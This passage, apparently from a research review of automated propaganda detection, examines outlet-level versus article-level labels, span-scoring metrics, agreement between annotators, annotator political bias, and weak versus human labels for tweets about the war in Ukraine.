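After the deadline, Saleh and colleagues added the remaining features, including word lists, vocabulary richness and readability. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 76.0% on the 645 articles with human labels, but fell from 54.8% to 51.6% on 150,000 articles with outlet labels, where guessing would get about 50%. They blame errors in the outlet labels. That is plausible, but they had also tuned the system on the 645 articles, which would raise its accuracy on them. Either way, a developer who had only outlet labels would have dropped features that seemed to help predict human judgments.

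### When readers can't see the outlet

Outlet labels still have some value. In the French study, Faye and colleagues mixed 48 articles from propaganda sites with 47 from national newspapers, removed the web addresses, and had six people mark each article yes or no on eleven labels, including "propaganda", "subjective", "exaggeration" and "adequate sources". The annotators applied every label except "satirical", which they hardly ever used, at clearly different rates to the two groups. They rarely called a newspaper article propaganda, and never called one fake news.

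The annotators included the designers of the experiment, who knew what they were looking for. Five articles named their own outlet, and eleven stopped at a paywall, but the main contrasts remained without those 16 articles. The annotators may have recognised a house style too, but their judgments on sources and exaggeration are relevant to whether an article is propaganda.

But the sites were an easy case. All five appeared after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and expert organizations had identified them as propaganda outlets. One of them, War on Fakes, existed to deny allegations of Russian war crimes. A label for such a site will be right more often than one for a general political magazine, and in QProp readers rejected at least 38% of the sampled propaganda labels.

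The quality of outlet labels also varies in research on political leaning. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) uses 34,737 articles that AllSides labeled individually as left, center or right. Only 3.1% had a different label from their outlet. AllSides picks articles to represent a side of a debate, so mismatches are probably more common in an outlet's full output.

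Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019) got a very different result in the Netherlands in *DpgMedia2019*. They classed three national newspapers as partisan because their subscribers leaned left. Readers judged between 25% and 29% of those newspapers' articles to be partisan, compared with 24% at *Algemeen Dagblad*, which was in the non-partisan group. Readers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so their judgments are a weak standard. But by that standard, the outlet label carried almost no information about whether an individual article from these newspapers was partisan.

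### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to keep every outlet's articles together, either all in the training data or all in the test data. This gives a more realistic estimate of how the detector will perform on new outlets, though it doesn't improve the detector. Baly and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison than the one on QProp because they used the same 1,200 test articles whether or not the training data included other articles from the same outlets. With those articles, BERT, a transformer, predicted political leaning with a macro F1 of 80.2%. Without them, macro F1 was 35.5%, and accuracy was lower than always guessing the most common label would achieve. When they trained BERT to name the outlet instead, it picked the right one out of 73 for 80% of articles.

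Splitting the data by date is no substitute. When Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, performance hardly changed because outlets keep their house style from one year to the next. A larger model doesn't solve the problem either. DistilBERT, a small transformer, beat the word-based classifier on familiar topics, but its average precision, a measure of ranking quality, fell more than twice as much on new topics.

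Baly and colleagues also tried two ways of making a model ignore the outlet. In adversarial training, a second classifier guesses the outlet from the numbers with which the model represents an article. Training rewards the model for predicting political leaning and for making the second classifier fail:

total loss = error on leaning − λ × error on outlet

The best value of λ was 0.7. This raised BERT's macro F1 on unseen outlets from 35.5% to 43.9%.

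The other method, triplet loss, did better, at 48.3%. It uses sets of three articles on the same topic. The first two have the same leaning but come from different outlets. The third comes from the same outlet as the first but has a different leaning. Writing D for the distance between two articles' representations, the loss is

max(D(first, second) − D(first, third) + ε, 0)

The loss reaches zero only when the article with the same leaning is closer to the anchor article than the one from the same outlet is, by at least the margin ε. Adding information about each outlet's Twitter followers raised macro F1 to 64.3%, but it also made the prediction depend on the outlet again. A propaganda detector built this way would base part of an article's score on who follows its outlet.

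Neither method suits a collection like QProp, where every article takes its outlet's label. Triplet loss needs two articles from the same outlet with different labels, and no such pair exists. Adversarial training that removed all information about the outlet would also remove all information about the label.

In 2026, Faye and colleagues tested another remedy on English articles from the pro-Russian sites and mainstream press. They compared a classifier that used only vocabulary with their hybrid, which also used genre, topic and persuasion techniques. On unseen outlets, the vocabulary-only classifier had an F1 of 0% and the hybrid 88.4%, so the remedy appears to work very well.

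The experiment doesn't show that the extra features help a detector recognise propaganda from new outlets. The vocabulary-only detector was right on 20.54% of the articles from unseen outlets, which is what a program would get by flagging nothing if 79.46% of them were propaganda. Flagging everything would then give an accuracy of 79.46% and an F1 of about 88.5%. The hybrid's accuracy on these articles was 79.45%, and its F1 was no higher than 88.5% on them, on a random split, or on splits by the newspapers' politics and credibility.

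Labeling articles individually is the more direct remedy. In Yeh's thesis, classifiers trained on article labels had F1 scores about 10% higher on average than those trained on outlet labels, although the outlet-trained classifiers found more of the partisan articles. Removing the features that best identified outlets did not help. In the hyperpartisan news competition, according to Baly and colleagues, all the top systems did best when trained only on the human-labeled articles, without the hundreds of thousands that had outlet labels.

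Article labels don't entirely prevent a model from learning to recognise outlets. In Baly and colleagues' experiment, BERT was trained on article labels but still failed on new outlets, because 97% of those labels matched the outlet's. The most useful training articles are those whose labels differ from their outlet's, such as an ordinary news report on a propaganda site or a planted article in a respected newspaper, but people have to read many articles to find them.

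## What do detectors of propaganda techniques measure, and do people agree on the answers?

Annotators can also label spans of text within an article. In 2019, Da San Martino and colleagues had professionals mark spans that use any of 18 propaganda techniques to create the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. A detector trained on these spans has to distinguish sentences from the same outlet, so recognising the outlet helps it much less.

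The corpus has 451 articles and 21,230 sentences. Outlet labels still determined which articles went into it. Sites that Media Bias/Fact Check lists as propagandistic supplied 372 articles, including 133 from Freedom Outpost, and 36 other outlets supplied the remaining 79. The propagandistic sites include all ten of QProp's propaganda outlets, so the training data is again mostly right-wing commentary.

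### The eighteen techniques

There is no agreed list of propaganda techniques. Miller named seven devices, one later handbook lists at least 24, and Wikipedia listed 69 in 2019. Da San Martino and colleagues kept only the techniques that occur in journalism and that a reader can judge without outside sources. The table sorts these techniques into the three groups from *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, none of which includes obfuscation.

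| Group | Technique | Example or description | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Loaded language | "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting" | 2,547 |
| | Name calling or labelling | "Republican congressweasels" | 1,294 |
| | Appeal to fear or prejudice | "stop those refugees; they are terrorists" | 367 |
| | Flag-waving | Supporting a war because it will be good for "our country" | 330 |
| | Slogans | "Make America great again!" | 172 |
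| Simplification | Repetition | Saying the same thing until the audience accepts it | 767 |
| | Exaggeration or minimisation | "the best of the best" | 571 |
| | Causal oversimplification | Blaming the Second World War on France alone | 233 |
| | Black-and-white fallacy | "There is no alternative to war" | 134 |
| | Thought-terminating cliché | "it is what it is" | 95 |
| Trust and argument | Doubt | "Can the same be said for the Obama Administration?" | 562 |
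| | Appeal to authority | Treating an expert's word as sufficient proof | 169 |
| | Whataboutism | Answering a criticism by calling the critic a hypocrite | 76 |
| | Reductio ad Hitlerum | Rejecting an idea because a hated group likes it | 66 |
| | Red herring | Changing the subject to something irrelevant | 48 |
| | Bandwagon | "Would you vote for Clinton as president? 57% say yes" | 17 |
| | Straw man | Refuting a caricature of the opponent's view | 15 |
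| None | Obfuscation | Using deliberately unclear words | 17 |

Loaded language and name calling make up 51% of all instances. Straw men, bandwagon appeals and obfuscation together account for 49 instances, or about one for every nine articles. A detector is therefore trained on many examples of emotive adjectives and insults but very few examples of bad arguments.

Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) used a longer list of 25 techniques in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* and got similarly uneven results. On Polish parliamentary debates, their fine-tuned transformer had an F1 of 0.59 for loaded language and 0 for straw men, although the test set had only six sentences with a straw man. People also find straw men hard to spot, because they have to remember what the opponent said earlier and notice a slight distortion, whereas they can recognize loaded language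 such as "congressweasels" from the word itself.

### Credit for a partly correct span

A technique detector has two jobs. Span identification means finding the words, and technique classification means naming the technique. Two people who both object to "stupid and petty" might mark slightly different stretches of the sentence, so Da San Martino and colleagues give a detector partial credit for an overlap. For a predicted span and a gold span with the same technique, the credit is

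credit = characters in both spans / h

and it is zero if the techniques differ. For precision, h is the length of the predicted span, and the total credit is divided by the number of predicted spans. For recall, h is the length of the gold span, and the divisor is the number of gold spans.

Suppose the gold span is "stupid and petty" (16 characters) and the detector marks only "petty" (five characters). Precision is 100% (5/5), recall is 31% (5/16), and F1 is 48%. If the detector also marks "Washington", which no annotator marked, precision drops to 50% and F1 to 38%. If it marks "petty" but labels it name calling when the gold label is loaded language, it scores zero.

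The best model in the 2019 paper first classified the whole sentence and used the result to scale its scores for individual words, so it rarely marked anything in a sentence it classified as free of propaganda. It reached an F1 of 39% for finding spans and 23% for both finding them and identifying the technique. A variant that only classified whether a sentence contained any technique reached an F1 of 61%, compared with 39% for flagging every sentence.

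*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) reports on a competition that used an enlarged corpus of 536 articles and scored the two jobs separately. Because some techniques were rare, the organisers cut the list to 14 by merging straw man and red herring with whataboutism, merging bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, and dropping obfuscation. For span identification, they merged overlapping spans before scoring so that a detector could not earn credit twice for the same words.

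Forty-four teams submitted results. Hitachi's team won span identification with an F1 of about 52%. ApplicaAI's team won technique classification, for which the organisers supplied the spans, with an F1 of about 62%. Both teams used transformers. Researchers have since tried large language models on the same corpus. The 52% isn't directly comparable with the 39% from 2019, because the test articles were new and at least three further experts had reviewed their labels.

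### How far trained annotators agree

These scores look low, and people don't reproduce each other's spans very well either. Two annotators read each article independently, then met with a third person, the consolidator, to settle the final labels. Da San Martino and colleagues measured how much the two annotators agreed before that meeting.

Simple percentage agreement doesn't work for this, because the annotators choose where the spans are as well as what to call them. The researchers used gamma, a measure by Mathet and colleagues. It pairs one annotator's spans with the other's in whatever way fits best. A pair costs more the further apart its boundaries are and, if labels count, when the two labels differ. A span with no partner has a fixed cost. The average cost is called the disorder, and gamma compares it with the disorder expected if the annotators had placed their spans at random:

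gamma = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

Gamma is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On spans alone, one pair of annotators had a gamma of 0.30 and the other 0.34, so each pair disagreed about two-thirds as much as expected by chance. Da San Martino and colleagues call gamma a pessimistic measure but still consider these values low. When the technique had to match too, gamma fell only to 0.24 and 0.28. The annotators seldom assigned different techniques to the same words. Much more often, one marked something that the other hadn't marked at all.

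There were 11,122 instances that only one annotator had spotted. After discussion, the teams kept 5,921 of them, or 53%, as gold labels. The share kept varied by annotator, from 70% and 48% for the two people in one team to 57% and 31% in the second. A low share could mean that someone marked too much or argued less forcefully in the meeting.

The 5,921 retained instances that only one annotator had found equal 79% of the 7,485 instances in the finished corpus. If the two counts are comparable, both annotators independently found only about a fifth of the instances now used to score detectors.

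### The highest score worth having

These counts also give a rough estimate of how a trained annotator would score if graded like a detector. Suppose that both annotators had found the other 1,564 gold instances. They would then have made 11,122 + 2 × 1,564 = 14,250 marks in total, of which 5,921 + 2 × 1,564 = 9,049 were kept, for a precision of 64%. Both annotators could have marked each of the 7,485 gold instances, so recall is 9,049 / 14,970, or 60%, and F1 is about 62%.

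This estimate counts whole instances, so it can't be compared directly with the competition's scores, which count characters. The annotators also helped decide the gold labels they were scored against, so an equally competent person from outside the team would probably score lower.

A detector could still score above 62%, since training on hundreds of articles can average out individual mistakes in the labels. At some point, though, a higher score would only mean that the detector imitates two small teams' habits more closely. A new team could help find that point by annotating the same articles and checking how well its final labels match the old ones.

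Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, did something close to this with memes. Two annotators and a consolidator labelled each meme with 22 techniques, and an expert in argumentation then relabelled 1,661 of them. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the larger of the two annotation teams, the average kappa between individual annotators and the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the week. After the annotators discussed and consolidated their labels, kappa with the expert rose to between 0.46 and 0.61, but the consolidated labels still differed substantially from the expert's.

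The expert found that the annotators had missed 1,102 techniques, marked 706 that were not there, and marked the right words but chosen the wrong technique in 193 cases. Weekly feedback reduced false marks much more than misses. If the annotators of the news corpus also missed techniques, some of a detector's apparent false alarms are correct.

Bassi and colleagues also found that agreement between annotators did not predict agreement with the expert. This finding is less certain because it rests on one expert, who could also be wrong, and on 13 weekly figures, which are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. It is still plausible, because two annotators can agree with each other when they share a misunderstanding.

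In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024), six teams with 51 annotators in all labelled Facebook posts about the war in Gaza as propaganda or not. Each team wrote its own guidelines. Average kappa was 0.40 within teams and 0.19 between them. The team with the best internal agreement, at 0.70, reached only 0.22 with the other teams. A developer who had only that team's labels would think the task well defined.

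### Techniques or intentions

Researchers label techniques partly because intentions are even harder to agree on. In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) had annotators label the aim of propaganda tweets, with categories such as shifting blame and confusing the audience. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.31 for aims, compared with 0.59 for a list of techniques. Annotators often disagreed about aims because several were plausible at once.

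Naming techniques is not always much easier. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, the source of that list of techniques, three annotators chose the main technique in 355 tweets that other people had already labelled as propaganda. All three agreed on only 7.6%, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 at chance level, was 0.12. When they only had to choose one of the three broad groups, unanimous agreement rose to 28%. Many tweets use several techniques, so the annotators also had to decide which mattered most. The gap between 0.12 and 0.59 suggests that the annotation procedure matters at least as much as the list.

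Two annotators labelled 200 Ukrainian memes for *UkrMeme* (2026). Their kappa was 0.78 on whether a meme was free of propaganda techniques, but 0.15 on loaded language. The paper attributes the lower figure to how rarely loaded language occurred, which makes kappa unstable. Still, people who label a whole meme can agree that it uses some technique without agreeing on which, while the annotators of news articles mainly disagreed on whether a given phrase used one at all.

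### Does an annotator's politics change the label?

Da San Martino and colleagues hired professional annotators partly because ordinary annotators tend to overlook propaganda they agree with. They also expected specific techniques to be easier to judge impartially than "propaganda" as a whole. That is plausible for slogans but less obvious for loaded language, because whether "cowardly" is an unfair word for a vote depends partly on what one thinks of the vote.

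There seems to be no published experiment in which left-wing and right-wing annotators mark propaganda techniques in the same articles under the same guidelines. The news corpus can't fill this gap because it had only four first-stage annotators, and any effect of their politics couldn't be separated from differences in diligence. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* used annotators with a range of ideological views to mark techniques in Indian news articles, so comparing their labels by ideology would be a useful start.

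*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* cites a 2023 study by Erlich and Garner that linked pro-Russian views to a weaker ability to identify propaganda. This suggests that people's political views affect their judgments of propaganda, but recognising a Russian claim is a different task from marking a rhetorical device.

FIGNEWS annotators labeled about 58% of posts originally in Hebrew as propaganda, compared with 43% of posts in the other four languages. The posts themselves may have differed, since many of the Hebrew ones came from the media of a country at war. But the annotators also knew each post's original language, which Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge may have primed them. Without a breakdown of the labels by the annotators' own views, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.

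Researchers have directly tested whether people's politics affect how they apply other political labels, and most of these tests find small effects. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) asked 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States what position a party was taking in a sentence. When the sentence was explicit, a respondent's ideological distance from the party made practically no difference to the answers. When it was vague, such as a party saying that "many immigrants are crossing our borders", distance shifted the answers by up to about ten percentage points, and the pattern differed between the two countries. In an exploratory analysis, replacing the party's name with "X" reduced mistakes on the vague sentences.

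For *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020), annotators judged whether a sentence implied that global warming is a serious concern. Republican annotators were about 1.05 times as likely as others to say it did. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), party affiliation affected how annotators classified the subject of a comment, but not whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or regretted it.

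Labels that require a judgment of fairness are closer to propaganda labels, and the evidence about them is more worrying, though less precise. Annotators for *In Plain Sight* (2019), a study of media bias, sometimes marked mentions of policies they disliked as negative bias. For example, a liberal might see bias in the mere statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law. In the Dutch partisanship data of Yeh and colleagues, annotators who placed themselves on the extreme right used the "partisan" labels less than other groups.

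For *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) collected about 82,000 ratings of political images from 5,575 American adults. Political and social identity shaped the ratings so consistently that a classifier could learn to predict which groups would view an image more favourably. Sirotkina concludes that giving such an image a single score hides the disagreement that matters. How favourably people view an image is more subjective than whether a sentence contains a slogan, so the result may apply better to loaded language than to the other propaganda techniques.

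### From marked sentences to a document score

Comparing outlets or forums, as *From the Stage to the Audience* (Balalau and Horincar, 2021) does with political forums on Reddit, requires a number for each text. The simplest rule, which *ProBel* (2026) uses, counts a text as propagandistic if it contains at least one technique. Another rule uses the share of sentences that contain a technique. The table applies both rules to an invented newspaper column.

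| | Sentence | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane library. | |
| 2 | Six councillors voted for closure and five against. | |
| 3 | It was a shameful act of vandalism. | Loaded language |
| 4 | The branch opened in 1964. | |
| 5 | The council says closure will save £90,000 a year. | |
| 6 | Can anyone trust these people with a budget? | Doubt |
| 7 | Last year they spent £200,000 on new offices. | Whataboutism? |
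| 8 | The library had 41,000 visits in the same year. | |
| 9 | Without it, no child on the east side will ever read again. | Exaggeration |
| 10 | The council meets again on Friday. | |

The column is propagandistic under the first rule and scores 3/10, or 0.3, under the second. The score rises to 0.4 if the annotator considers sentence 7 whataboutism instead of a fair comparison. Joining sentences 4 and 5 with a semicolon would raise it from 0.3 to 0.33, because the column would then have nine sentences. A second insult in sentence 3 would not change the score, because it counts sentences, not spans.

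A detector's mistakes also distort the score. In the 2019 test set, 24% of sentences contained a technique, and the best sentence detector had a precision of 60% and a recall of 62%. From these figures, it must have wrongly flagged about 13% of the sentences without a technique. If q is the true share of sentences with a technique and the detector makes errors at the same rates everywhere, then

expected score = 0.62 × q + 0.13 × (1 − q)

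An article with no techniques has an expected score of 0.13. The expected score is 0.28 for the library column, where q = 0.3, and 0.42 for an article with twice as much rhetoric. Averaging over many articles removes the random variation but not this compression, so the measured gap between two outlets is about half the true gap.

The at-least-one rule performs much worse. If the errors are independent, a ten-sentence article with no propaganda techniques has a 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or 75%, chance of at least one false flag. The articles in the corpus average 47 lines, and at that length the rule would label almost every article as propaganda.

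### What a technique count leaves out

Even a perfect detector would measure only how much of a text uses the listed kinds of rhetoric. The library column would score 0.3 even if every fact in it is true, the author sincerely wants to save the library, and the town would be better off if the column succeeded. The score would be the same if the author had made up the 41,000 visits, because a false number in plain words matches none of the techniques.

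*SemEval-2020 Task 11*, for example, illustrates repetition with Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, which few people would call harmful. Its example of a slogan is a sentence reporting that Trump tweeted "BUILD THE WALL!" A newspaper that only quotes the tweet gets the same label as one that endorses it.

The corpus by Piskorski and colleagues shows that honest political speech can score high. Annotators found a technique in 50% of the sentences in Bulgarian parliamentary debates and 46% in Polish ones, compared with 59% in Russian Telegram posts, most of them about the war in Ukraine. All three are far above the 24% in the English test articles, even though the English corpus draws mostly on propaganda outlets. The longer list of techniques and different annotators probably explain part of the gap. But members of parliament are supposed to persuade, so their speeches will score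 high on a measure of persuasive language.

The main argument for counting techniques is that people can check the result. Da San Martino and colleagues point out that marked spans show readers why a system judged an article propagandistic, and hope this will teach readers to spot the techniques themselves. A reader who considers sentence 7 a fair comparison can remove its flag and recalculate the score, which is impossible with Proppy's 0.95 for the Fox News column. False flags are easier to check than misses, though, because the flagged words are marked, while finding a straw man that the detector missed requires going through the whole article.

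## How are tweets scored, and what changes when texts are short?

The tweets in HQP average 220 characters, or roughly 40 words, while articles in QProp average more than 600 words. Researchers score such short texts for propaganda in three ways. They can join a user's tweets into a text as long as an article and run a news detector on it, which assumes that the detector's features mean the same thing in a string of tweets as in an article. They can train a new detector on tweets with weak labels, based on the reputation of the account that posted a tweet or on replies that accuse it of propaganda. This assumes that the reputation or the accusation is right. Or they can pay people to label tweets and train a detector on those labels, in which case the detector learns whatever the labelers were told to look for.

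### Joining tweets into articles

Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues (2022), in *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, ran Proppy on tweets about the 2019 British general election. They left out retweets and merged each user's tweets, in chronological order, into chunks about as long as Proppy's training articles. Proppy gave each chunk a propaganda score, and the user's score was a summary of the chunk scores, such as the median.

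Single tweets were not scored because several of Proppy's features depend on text length. One is the Gunning fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of long words to estimate the years of schooling needed to read a text. "Stop the war now" scores 1.6, while "Stop the war immediately" scores 11.6 because one of its four words is long. In a 600-word article, replacing a short word with a long one changes the index by less than 0.1.

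The vocabulary measures have the same problem. A 20-word tweet that repeats no word has a type–token ratio of 1. Thirty such tweets combined might contain 300 different words out of 600, a ratio of 0.5, although the author's vocabulary hasn't changed. Yule's K is 0 for a ten-word tweet without repetition and 200 if a single word occurs twice. In a 600-word text, using a word a second time adds less than 0.1. Honoré's R can't be calculated for a tweet without a repeated word, because its formula divides by zero. Training articles hardly ever have such extreme values, so weights learned from articles are unreliable for interpreting them.

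Chunking solves the problem of length, but the chunks still differ from articles. They contain hashtags, usernames and links, and thirty separate tweets don't develop an argument the way an article does. Hristakieva and colleagues didn't filter the tweets by topic, which probably did little harm in their study because they had collected them through election hashtags and the accounts of the two main parties. In a general collection, a chunk could mix politics with football and birthday wishes.

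A chunk's score is very weak evidence about any one tweet in it. A chunk of 16 tweets might score 0.7 because of one long rant or because all 16 are slightly slanted. Where one chunk ends and the next begins can also change a user's average score, even if the tweets stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary chunk has a sum z of −3 in Proppy's formula and that each furious tweet adds 2. If a user's two furious tweets fall into the same chunk, the user's two chunks score 0.73 and 0.05, an average of 0.39. If they fall into different chunks, both chunks score 0.27, so the average is also 0.27.

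Users in the study had about 32 original tweets each. At 40 words per tweet, that makes only two 640-word chunks, too few for accidents like this to average out.

To check the scores, Hristakieva and colleagues inspected some of the classified tweets by hand and found the results "meaningful and satisfactory". They don't report precision or recall for chunks of tweets, and Proppy's developers tested it on news articles, so its error rates on these chunks are unknown.

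### Labels from accounts and from accusers

*Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) labels tweets by the account that posted them. Its dataset, TWE, contains 8,963 tweets that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, posted in 2016, and 8,963 ordinary tweets from June 2009. This method has the same weakness as labeling articles by their outlet, because a troll account can also post ordinary local news.

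The seven-year gap is a further problem because a program could do well on TWE by recognising the names and events of 2016. When Wang and colleagues removed proper nouns, the F1 of logistic regression fell from 81.7% to 76.2%, so names helped somewhat. Other changes in how people used Twitter between 2009 and 2016 remain in the data.

In *TWEETSPIN*, Vijayaraghavan and Vosoughi (2022) searched for other Twitter users' replies that name a propaganda technique, such as "This is what's called the bandwagon fallacy", and gave that label to the tweet being criticized. They also searched for phrases typical of a technique, such as "experts say" for appeal to authority. The two searches produced about 210,000 tweets, three-quarters of them labelled with one of the 18 techniques from the news corpus.

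This method assumes the accusers are right. But people mostly accuse their opponents, and calling an argument a red herring can be a way to avoid answering it. Widely read tweets also attract more accusations.

Vijayaraghavan and Vosoughi had three online workers check 1,000 tweets. The majority vote matched 89.3% of the weak labels, and agreement among the workers (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.85. That agreement is surprisingly high for a choice among 19 labels, since annotators agreed little on a similar task in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*. Perhaps the search phrases made the labels easy to guess. For example, a tweet found by searching for "Hitler" is easy to label as reductio ad Hitlerum.

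TWEETSPIN also shows how much a short text depends on the conversation around it. One user wrote that signing away your life and dying in a war is certainly less than debt. Without the earlier tweets, a reader couldn't know that the discussion was about student loans or that the label was "red herring". Giving BERT the earlier tweets raised its F1 from 27.9% to 32.9%. A more elaborate model that also used grammar and background knowledge reached 63.7%. Chunking discards the conversation because it places a tweet next to its author's previous tweet instead of the one it answers.

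### Thirty thousand tweets read by people

Maarouf and colleagues collected the tweets for HQP from February 2021 to October 2022. About 2.5 million had received replies or quotes containing word pairs such as "Russian" and "propaganda", and another 2.5 million were random tweets about the war. After duplicates, very short tweets and tweets in other languages were removed, about 3.2 million remained. The researchers sampled 30,000 of these, favouring tweets that contained phrases from a list of 189 compiled for TWEETSPIN, such as "nobody talks about". HQP is therefore far from a random sample of tweets about the war.

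Two annotators, both university students from Britain or the United States, labelled each tweet. The researchers repeated 7.5% of the batches, either because an annotator did badly on ten tweets the team had already labelled or because the two annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.4 or lower. When the two disagreed on a tweet, one of the 25 best annotators decided. In total, 4,610 tweets were labelled as propaganda.

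The two workers' kappa was 0.71, well above most figures for propaganda techniques, though discarding the worst batches probably raised it. If both workers marked 15% of tweets as propaganda, they agreed on about 92% of tweets, but when one marked a tweet as propaganda, the other did so only about 75% of the time. Scoring one worker's labels against the other's would therefore give an F1 of about 75%, not far above the best model's 70%.

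Maarouf and colleagues then compared the human labels with weak labels, which counted a tweet as propaganda if it came from the accused group. The two agreed on only 41% of tweets. Labeling every tweet as not propaganda would have matched the human labels on 85%. More than half of the tweets that people judged not to be propaganda must therefore have come from the accused group.

They also trained BERTweet, a transformer pre-trained on tweets, on each kind of label and tested it on human-labelled tweets from HQP. Since TWEETSPIN isn't public, they recreated it with the same method. All figures are percentages.

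| Training labels | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWE (account) | 14.75 | 53.47 | 47.22 |
| HQP's tweets with weak labels (accusation) | 16.16 | 68.22 | 56.64 |
| TWEETSPIN, recreated (accusation) | 23.33 | 59.25 | 63.85 |
| HQP (human) | 68.86 | 70.65 | 92.25 |

Flagging tweets at random would have a precision of about 15%, so the detector trained on TWE had learned nothing useful for this test. BERT did slightly better than BERTweet with TWEETSPIN's labels, reaching an AUC of 64.03%, the best result for any weak labels. Maarouf and colleagues describe the rise from 64.03% to 92.25% as an improvement of about 44%. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) misreports this 28-point difference as 44 points.

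The human labels are clearly better for finding what HQP's annotators were looking for, but part of their advantage comes from a difference in definitions. An accusation of "war propaganda" against a pro-Ukrainian tweet might be fair, but it counts as wrong under HQP's rules. TWEETSPIN's workers had no such rule, which may partly explain why they approved 89% of its labels, while only 41% of the weak labels in HQP matched the human ones.

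Good results are possible with far fewer than the full 30,000 labels. A RoBERTa model reached an AUC of 80% with 512 human-labelled tweets. A team studying another conflict could therefore label its own tweets with fairly little work.

### Side and manner

HQP's workers counted only pro-Russian propaganda, and their guidelines specifically included pro-Russian slogans and hashtags. The all-capitals tweet about closing the sky over Ukraine is therefore labelled "not propaganda". A tweet in the same style that read "STOP NATO AGGRESSION AGAINST RUSSIA" would count as propaganda under the rule on slogans, because it takes Russia's side.

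A detector trained on these labels has to learn which side a tweet takes, and it can learn little from emotional language. Maarouf and colleagues found that swear words made up 0.195% of the words in propaganda tweets and 0.196% in the others. Words for negative emotions made up 4.1% and 3.8%, respectively. That difference is statistically significant because there are so many tweets, but ranking tweets by their share of these words would give an AUC of only about 52% if the shares were normally distributed.

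The tweets' targets are much more informative. Of the 4,610 propaganda tweets, 2,266 attack Ukraine, 1,285 attack other opponents such as Western countries, and 914 support Russia. An author's side is immediately clear from terms like "denazification" and #ZelenskyWarCriminal.

Word counts can't rule out that the detector also uses subtler features of style. A direct test would be to swap the names of the two sides in each tweet and measure how much the scores change.

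Stähelin and colleagues came close to such a test in 2026, when they gave four language models 200 HQP tweets, half of them propaganda. Without further training, the models often flagged "non-propaganda" tweets that contained heated terms such as "closethesky", "sendnatotoukraine" and "genocide". They did this much less often after fine-tuning on 210 labelled tweets.

Some of this improvement is real, because the models also stopped flagging neutral reports on the war. But a tweet urging NATO to enter Ukraine fits the Institute's definition of propaganda quite well. When the untrained models flagged such tweets, they were wrong only under HQP's rule, and fine-tuning taught them to stop flagging one side's slogans.

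Tonneau and colleagues also label by side, and they state that a label records support for a narrative and is not a judgment of the author's or publisher's views. A detector trained on such labels gives misleading results when someone uses it to measure propaganda in general. If 10% of the posts on both a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian forum are slogans, a detector that reproduces HQP's rule perfectly will flag 10% of the posts on one forum and 0% on the other.

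The problem can also carry over into research that reuses the data. HQP's technique labels are weak labels, assigned using a phrase list, but Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) treat them as human annotations in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*. They asked six language models to play a left-leaning or right-leaning user and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse a text. On tweets with a technique label, the "right-leaning" ratings averaged 1.02 points higher than the "left-leaning" ones, compared with 0.08 points higher on tweets without one. For news, the gap was 0.51 with a label and 0.24 without.

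Antelmi and colleagues conclude that playing a partisan polarises the models' responses, particularly to persuasion techniques. With the tweets, though, the models may have responded to the side a tweet takes instead of its rhetoric. Judging by the counts, only HQP's propaganda tweets have technique labels, so nearly all the labelled tweets favour Russia, while the comparison group includes pro-Ukrainian slogans. The effect was much smaller in the news corpus, which doesn't label by side.

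*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* labels politics and propaganda separately. It defines politics as a topic and propaganda as "a communication pattern", so a post can have either label, both or neither.

### What annotators disagreed about

Maarouf and colleagues published some of the tweets on which HQP's two annotators disagreed. One was "If you still support Biden, you owe America an apology." It is plainly partisan, but it doesn't mention Russia, and weakening an American president might or might not serve the Russian government. Another was "Putin Says Russia 'Has Not Lost Anything'", which could be a newspaper headline or an attempt to spread Putin's claim. A third, "Lol be civil, but also vote communism", may just be a joke. Knowing who posted each tweet and why would help more than rereading it.

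They also list tweets that are hard to classify. The writer of one tweet says "I do not support Russia" but calls the number of Nazis in Ukraine "staggering". Its final label is propaganda, although the writer may sincerely believe the claim and not be trying to influence anyone. The tweet "Explain to me again how Russia is a threat to the United States" is labelled as not propaganda, though it could easily be a rhetorical question in Russia's favour.

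The researchers acknowledge that some labels are wrong. One tweet is labeled propaganda even though it insists that the war is Russia's and not just Putin's, which is hardly a pro-Russian message. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* found more doubtful cases by having a language model search 4,534 of HQP's propaganda tweets for techniques. The model found none in 94 of them. When the researchers read these 94, they found fairly clear propaganda in 30, but most of the others were news, discussion or opinion.

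The model found at least one technique in the other 98% of the propaganda tweets. The researchers didn't run it on HQP's non-propaganda tweets, and it might have found loaded language and slogans in many of those too. The 98% figure therefore doesn't show that techniques distinguish propaganda tweets from other tweets.

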